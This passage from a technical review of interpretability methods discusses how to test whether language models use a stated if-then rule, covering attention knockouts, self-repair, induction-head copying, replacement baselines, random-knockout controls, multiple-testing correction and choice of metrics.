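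Learned subspaces sometimes transfer. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts in which a cup was one colour in reality and another in a context such as a painting or someone's belief. A subspace trained to control which colour the model gave in one kind of context also worked in others. Its effect there was 0.71–0.89, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect within the original kind of context. But the colour words were the same throughout, so this is closer to the transfer between languages than to the transfer from "dog/cat" to "fox/owl".

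Ablation results need a similar check. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a head in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to handle time arithmetic. Removing it and four others damaged the answers, and restoring its output repaired most of the damage. Quirke then copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying from a prompt with the same operation raised the corresponding score even more, by 1.338, so the head carried general context rather than the choice of operation.

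A transfer can also fail because the method is too weak to detect a shared mechanism. Quirke found that a vector known to encode a task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for something else. A weak method can't fully explain the failure on new words in *Test, then Route*, since the same patch overrode an explicit rule in Tamil and Chinese.

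### Choosing a word through attention

The failed transfer doesn't rule out a general procedure for choosing the answer. An attention head at the last token might use the truth value to attend to one of the two consequents and copy that word. The choice would then lie in where the head attends. The last token's vector would contain a truth value before the head and a word after it, so a search at that token might find only a direction tied to the word.

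This is speculation, but other results from *Test, then Route* fit it. In Gemma-3-4B, the researchers looked for the heads that transmit the effects of changing the number and of swapping the rule. The first five were the same for both, in the same order. Heads that copy whichever word the rule selects would produce this pattern. Attention ablation could test the idea more directly, because it acts on the link between the last token and the word.

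Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they did not test other positions in the network, more word pairs or non-linear methods. The models they used have at most 12 billion parameters, they ran each combination once, and they did the full search for a routing mechanism only in English. They claim to have located the steps but do not claim to have described the whole circuit.

### What the patching results imply for ablation

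These results suggest which layers a knockout would have to cover. The predictions that follow are untested and apply to Gemma-3-4B with this type of prompt.

If we blocked attention to the query number only from layer 20 onwards, the answer should stay the same. This would mean that the knockout had started too late, not that the model had not used the number. The same applies to the translation instructions that Sia and colleagues hid.

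The last token's vector doesn't seem to carry the chosen answer word until layer 23, so blocking the last token's attention to "dog" only in earlier layers should have little effect. Blocking that starts at layer 24 might also miss the main transfer. An experiment that blocked attention to the number and to the answer word in the same middle layers could therefore find that the model's output depends on one but not the other.

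The eight worked examples also complicate the test, because they contain both answer words and enough information to work out roughly where the threshold lies. A model could therefore infer the rule even if a researcher hid the sentence that states it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel notes that language models can apply abstract rules from just a few examples. If hiding the sentence left the answer unchanged, the model might still use the stated rule in prompts where the examples are absent or ambiguous.

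For the same reason, the patching results don't show whether the models used the stated rule or inferred one from the examples. The paper doesn't say whether the example labels were swapped along with the rule. If they were, a model could have answered every prompt correctly without reading the rule. If they weren't, the models followed the rule despite eight contradictory examples, which would be good evidence that they read it.

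### A combined design for the dog and cat prompt

A better test would leave out the worked examples and combine ablation with the four prompts. The original prompt is "If the light is red, say dog. If the light is green, say cat. The light is red. Answer:". One variant changes the fact to "The light is green", one swaps "dog" and "cat" in the rules, and one does both. The table compares a model that follows the rules with a model that always copies the first consequent.

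| Prompt | Correct answer | Word a rule-following model needs | Word a copying model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog | "dog", in the first rule | "dog", in the first rule |
| Fact changed | cat | "cat", in the second rule | "dog", in the first rule |
| Words swapped | cat | "cat", in the first rule | "cat", in the first rule |
| Both changed | dog | "dog", in the second rule | "cat", in the first rule |

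The experiment would first block attention to the satisfied consequent in the original prompt. This should make "dog" less likely in both models, so it would show only that the answer depends on that word.

Changing only the fact is the most informative step. The fact comes after the two rules, so the vectors at the rules' tokens stay the same. In a rule-following model, blocking "cat", the second rule's consequent, should now harm the answer, while blocking "dog", the first rule's consequent, should not. In the copying model, the answer should still depend on "dog".

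Swapping only the words tests whether the model prefers a particular word. The first rule still applies, but its consequent is now "cat". If the model depends on whichever word is in that position, its dependence isn't specific to "dog". With both changes, the correct answer is "dog" again, but it comes from the second rule, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position.

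For every prompt, the researcher should run separate knockouts of the satisfied consequent, the other consequent and an unrelated span. The researcher should run each knockout once at the answer position alone and once at all later positions, and include prompts that the model got wrong in the reported results. Some prompts should also use conditions such as "not red", to detect a model that only matches words.

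A researcher could also combine patching and blocking in the same run. They would first find a layer in which the final colon's vector carries the result of the test but not yet the answer word. They would then copy that vector from the prompt with the green light into the original run, where the text still says that the light is red. If the answer changes to "cat", they would repeat the run and block the colon's attention to "cat" in the layers after the patch. If this prevents the change and blocking "dog" does not, the result of the test probably determines which consequent the model reads. If the answer still changes to "cat" despite the block, the word may have reached the colon through another token, so the researcher should repeat the test with "cat" hidden from every later position in all layers.

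## Backup routes, side effects and controls

An ablation can mislead for reasons other than relay routes. An answer can survive because another part of the model or the prompt compensates for the loss, or change because the knockout disturbed the model in some unrelated way.

### Self-repair

When a researcher removes one component of a network, later components often change their output and partly compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the first known case of this self-repair, in GPT-2 Small. For a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. If a researcher removes them, later heads partly restore the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Two heads that normally lower the copied name's score account for 39% of this recovery.

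McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In the examples they show, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late multilayer perceptrons that normally lower the answer's score also lowered it less.

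Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. Their measure compares the changes that an ablation causes:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

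Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is not a reaction to the damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that separates the two answers. The researchers varied this signal in steps and measured how much 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

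E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when nothing separates "true" from "false", and −1 when the signal is that of the opposite statement. The slope γ is a constant for each unit. It was negative for 52 of the 68 units, so those units contributed more as the signal fell. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91).

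A later neuron can seem to compensate for an ablated head even when it responds to the head's output in the same way as before. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the score for "dog", and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head adds. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so "dog" loses 2 points instead of 4. The ablation understates the head's direct effect of 4 points but correctly measures its net effect of 2.

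The main evidence for this account comes from one true-or-false task. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable later heads also fitted a line, each with a negative slope.

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and layer normalisation then enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it. The two groups intervened on different components and tasks, so both estimates could be right.

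Self-repair is probably a bigger problem for experiments on single heads than for the test of the satisfied consequent. If no later token can attend to "dog" in any layer, a backup head cannot retrieve the word, because the prompt contains it only once. Later neurons could still reduce the measured effect by no longer suppressing "dog". But if a researcher blocks attention to "dog" in only a few heads, the other heads can still attend to it, which is another reason to start by blocking it in every head.

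### Copying from worked examples

The prompt can also contain a backup route, because a model that can't attend to a rule may copy the answer from a worked example. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured how much two models of that time relied on such copying.

Crosbie and Shutova's prompts contain examples but no stated rule. In one task, the label is "Foo" for sequences that repeat two letters, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" for random sequences. The model has to label a new sequence, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. To find induction heads, Crosbie and Shutova gave each model random tokens repeated four times and ranked its heads by how much they attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

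The first intervention replaced the output of each top head with its average. The second left the head in place and knocked out only the edges that form the induction pattern. In the letter tasks, those edges lead to labels, colons and line breaks that followed a similar token earlier. The table shows accuracy in percent on the repetition task with ten examples.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
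|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Induction pattern blocked in those heads | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Random 1% of heads removed | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Induction pattern blocked in those heads | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7 | 84.1 |

Blocking the pattern in 1% of Llama's heads lowered its score by 26 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 5. The models evidently found the label largely by matching the new sequence to the examples.

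This matching also works when the words differ. In another task, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") had one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") had the other. Neither word in the pair to be labelled appeared in the examples. Removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.2%, but removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%. Stopping at 1% would have hidden most of the model's dependence on these heads.

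If the prompt must include worked examples, the researcher can hide the rule alone, the examples alone, and then both, much as the Intel researchers did with option names and descriptions.

### Unusual internal states

On the repetition task, InternLM2-20B scored 61.2% with the induction pattern blocked in 3% of its heads and 72.5% with the same heads removed altogether. Blocking the pattern also hurt performance more than removing the heads on all the other abstract tasks. This is odd, because removing a head takes away everything it reads from the prompt, including what it reads through the blocked edges.

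Crosbie and Shutova suggest that the blocked heads depend on their usual attention pattern. Some of the damage from the knockout probably arose because these heads kept running, with their attention pushed onto other tokens, and wrote misleading information into the residual stream. A knockout can therefore do damage by putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and a researcher could mistake this damage for dependence on the blocked words.

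As in factual recall, the risk is probably greatest when the blocked token is an attention sink. Suppose a head has 0.8 of its attention on "dog", 0.15 on a sink and 0.05 on other words. Blocking "dog" leaves 0.75 on the sink and 0.25 on the other words, so the head becomes mostly idle. Suppose another head is already idle, with 0.9 on the sink and 0.1 on other words. Blocking the sink moves all of its attention to words that normally get only 0.1. Crosbie and Shutova blocked colons and line breaks along with the labels, which could explain some of the extra damage if some heads use those tokens as sinks.

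*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares the effect of removing blocks from a vision model with the effect of making changes of the same size in the same place that are unrelated to what the blocks computed. A researcher could apply a similar control to a knockout by recording how far the knockout moves the vector at the answer position, then moving the vector equally far in random directions. If the random changes do as much harm as hiding "dog", the harm is poor evidence that the model needed "dog".

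### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Removing a whole head means replacing its output, usually with zeros, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt (called resampling).

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda compared resampled outputs, the average output and zeros for a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Layer normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the average and 100% with zeros. For another head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

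Ahmad and colleagues explain why zero is not a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then has the strength

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In an invented example, the neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, so m is 2. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. This is past −1, where the neuron signals "false". For the false statement, Δ is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2, which strengthens the original signal.

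The average over many prompts is closer to neutral, but not for every pair. For example, if a pair's two values are 2.6 and 2.4 and the overall average is 2, the strength for the first prompt is −5.

A researcher can adapt these replacements to a single edge. The edge from position i to position j adds αᵢⱼvⱼ to the head's output, so the researcher can change either the weight αᵢⱼ or the value vector vⱼ.

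| Replacement | Whole head | Only the edge to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set the output to zero | Knock out the edge, or set its value vector to zero |
| Mean | Use the average output over many prompts | Keep the weight, but use the average value vector of many words in that place |
| Resampled | Use the output from another prompt | Keep the weight, but use the value vector from a prompt that says "cow" there |
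| Uniform attention | Attend equally to all available tokens | No equivalent |

The intervention in the last row replaces the head's whole attention pattern, so it has no single-edge version. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes this replacement in groups of heads.

The mean and resampled versions avoid renormalisation because they leave the attention weights unchanged. But a resampled "cow" also adds evidence for a new answer, so "dog" could lose its lead either because it lost support or because "cow" gained some. The mean value vector favours no particular word, though it may not resemble any real word's vector. A knockout and a mean replacement have different side effects, so a result that appears with both is more convincing.

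### Results that hold only for some prompts

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. These conflict prompts contain no if-then rule.

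GPT-2 Small recalled the true answer in only 5% of the prompts. The intervention multiplies the last token's attention to "Google" by five in the two suppressing heads that also appear in *Copy Suppression*. This raised the share of recalled answers to 46%, close to the original finding. The paper calls the intervention an ablation, although it increases attention.

When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, recalled answers became the majority in only three topics, including cars and computers, and the model still mostly copied in the others. Cars and computers made up over half of the original prompts. Many product names in these two topics contain the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so the prompt already contained the "recalled" answer.

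The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the intervention. When the second sentence was a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer for 49.8% of prompts with no change to its attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the head that most favoured the copied word and, separately, boosting two heads that favoured the true answer both raised the share of true answers only slightly, from 15% to 22%.

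An average over many prompts may reflect only the largest group of them. A study of in-prompt rules should vary the topic and wording and report results for each group. It should also check whether the model could guess the answer without following the rule. In "If the animal barks, say dog", for example, the word "barks" already suggests "dog".

A head's role can also be specific to one prompt. Quirke could not transfer the time-arithmetic head between operations, and the same pattern appeared in tests of eight heads or groups of heads in three models. Restoring their normal states at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 82% of the damage from removing them, but none of the eight passed the transfer test. Restoring one Llama head's state repaired 95% of the damage in its own prompt, but copying that state into another prompt made the source prompt's answer less likely.

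This transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke doesn't claim that no transferable states exist. But repairing an ablation within the same prompt is not enough to show that a head carries the rule.

### Control edges and random knockouts

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used stronger controls than most knockout studies. They asked the model, for example, whether a Feng Shui event should have a Chinese speaker, a Caucasian American speaker, or either. The expected answer in the benchmark is the Chinese speaker. The prompt doesn't state this rule, so the association has to come from the model's weights.

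To measure the association, they scored how strongly a model preferred "either" to naming a person:

S = log [P(either) / (P(first person) + P(second person))]

The "binding strength" is the size of the average change in S when an unrelated identity replaces the associated one. A general preference for one of the options largely cancels out, because it affects both versions of the prompt.

They selected two or three heads per model and knocked out the edges from the associated identity to the topic. Binding strength fell by 12–24% in the four instruction-tuned models. As a control, they knocked out the edges from the *unrelated* identity to the same topic in the same heads, and binding strength rose by 5–6%. General disruption is unlikely to explain why knocking out the same kind of edge had opposite effects. The control edges may have carried less attention, though, so removing them may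 have disturbed the models less.

The second control was a random baseline. Floro and Benedetto drew the same number of other heads at random from the same layers and applied the same knockout, 100 times for each of these models. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 random knockouts had as large an effect as knocking out the selected heads. A baseline of 100 draws can't support a p-value much below 0.01, but it shows directly how large an effect an arbitrary choice of heads can have.

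The statistical tests use each topic's average result because the 847 pairs of prompts cover only 66 topics, and prompts about the same topic are not independent.

Testing several models or layers also creates more chances for a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Floro and Benedetto corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

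1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, where q is the share of false findings that the researcher will accept.
3. Report the first k results as effects.

With p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20 and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results count as significant.

One weakness of the study is that it selected and tested the heads on the same prompts. The paper acknowledges this and notes that random heads had no comparable effect. It also found that the same heads mattered in the base versions of the models. A researcher looking for the layers in which a model reads "dog" could avoid the problem by using half of the prompts to choose the layers and the other half to test them.

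### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the difference between two logits can lead to different conclusions about the same knockout. In this invented example, the model can output only "dog", "cat" or "stop".

| Result of the knockout | Logits of "dog", "cat", "stop" | Probability of "dog" | "Dog" minus "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
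| Before the knockout | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 3 | dog |
| "Dog" loses support | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | dog |
| "Stop" takes over | 5, 2, 6 | 0.27 | 3 | stop |
| "Cat" takes over | 3, 3.5, 1 | 0.36 | −0.5 | cat |

Accuracy doesn't reflect the loss in the second row because "dog" is still the top answer. In the study by Floro and Benedetto, the knockout that cut Mistral-7B's binding strength by 23.5% lowered its accuracy on the cultural questions by only 4.5 points.

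Probability is more sensitive, but it hardly changes when a model is very confident. If "dog" and "cat" are the only likely words and the logit difference falls from 8 to 5, the probability of "dog" falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

The logit difference registers such changes, so it is a good main measure. But it misses the case in the third row, where a habit replaces the rule and the gap between "dog" and "cat" stays the same. Any measure that leaves out other answers has a similar problem. Dotsinski and colleagues report that boosting the two heads raised GPT-2's share of true answers on the question prompts to 94%, but that share counts only answers that were either the true word or the copied word. With the heads boosted, GPT-2 gave some other answer to 1,403 of the 4,329 prompts, so it gave the true answer to about 64% of all prompts.

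A change in scores is also weaker evidence than a change in answers. Quirke found that intervening on part of one head raised the log-probability of the target answer by 0.222 but changed none of the model's choices on prompts designed to be close calls. Prompts that shared the answer but not the computation moved the score about as much.

### Checklist for the satisfied-consequent test

| Step | Error it prevents |
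|---|---|
| Use the swap design, with "dog" and "cat" each correct half the time | Mistaking a preference for a word or position for rule following |
| Leave out worked examples and other copies of the answer | Missing the dependence because the model copied the answer from elsewhere |
| Start the prompt with a neutral sentence and leave its first token readable | Mistaking damage from a blocked attention sink for dependence on the rule |
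| Block all heads and layers first, both at the answer position alone and at all later positions | Missing the dependence because of backup heads or relay routes |
| Check that the blocked weights are really zero | Reading a software error as an unchanged answer |
| Hide the other consequent, the condition, the fact and an unrelated span in separate runs | Mistaking copying or general damage for rule following |
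| Repeat the test with a mean value vector in place of the knockout | Mistaking the effect of redistributed attention for the loss of "dog" |
| Compare with about 100 random knockouts and with random changes of the same size | Reading an ordinary disturbance as a specific effect |
| Choose layers and heads on separate prompts, and correct for the number of tests | Reporting a chance result |
| Record both logits, their combined probability and the changed answers | Missing a weaker preference for "dog" or a switch to a third word |
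| Repeat the test with new words, topics and phrasings, and report each group | Generalising from a quirk of one set of prompts |
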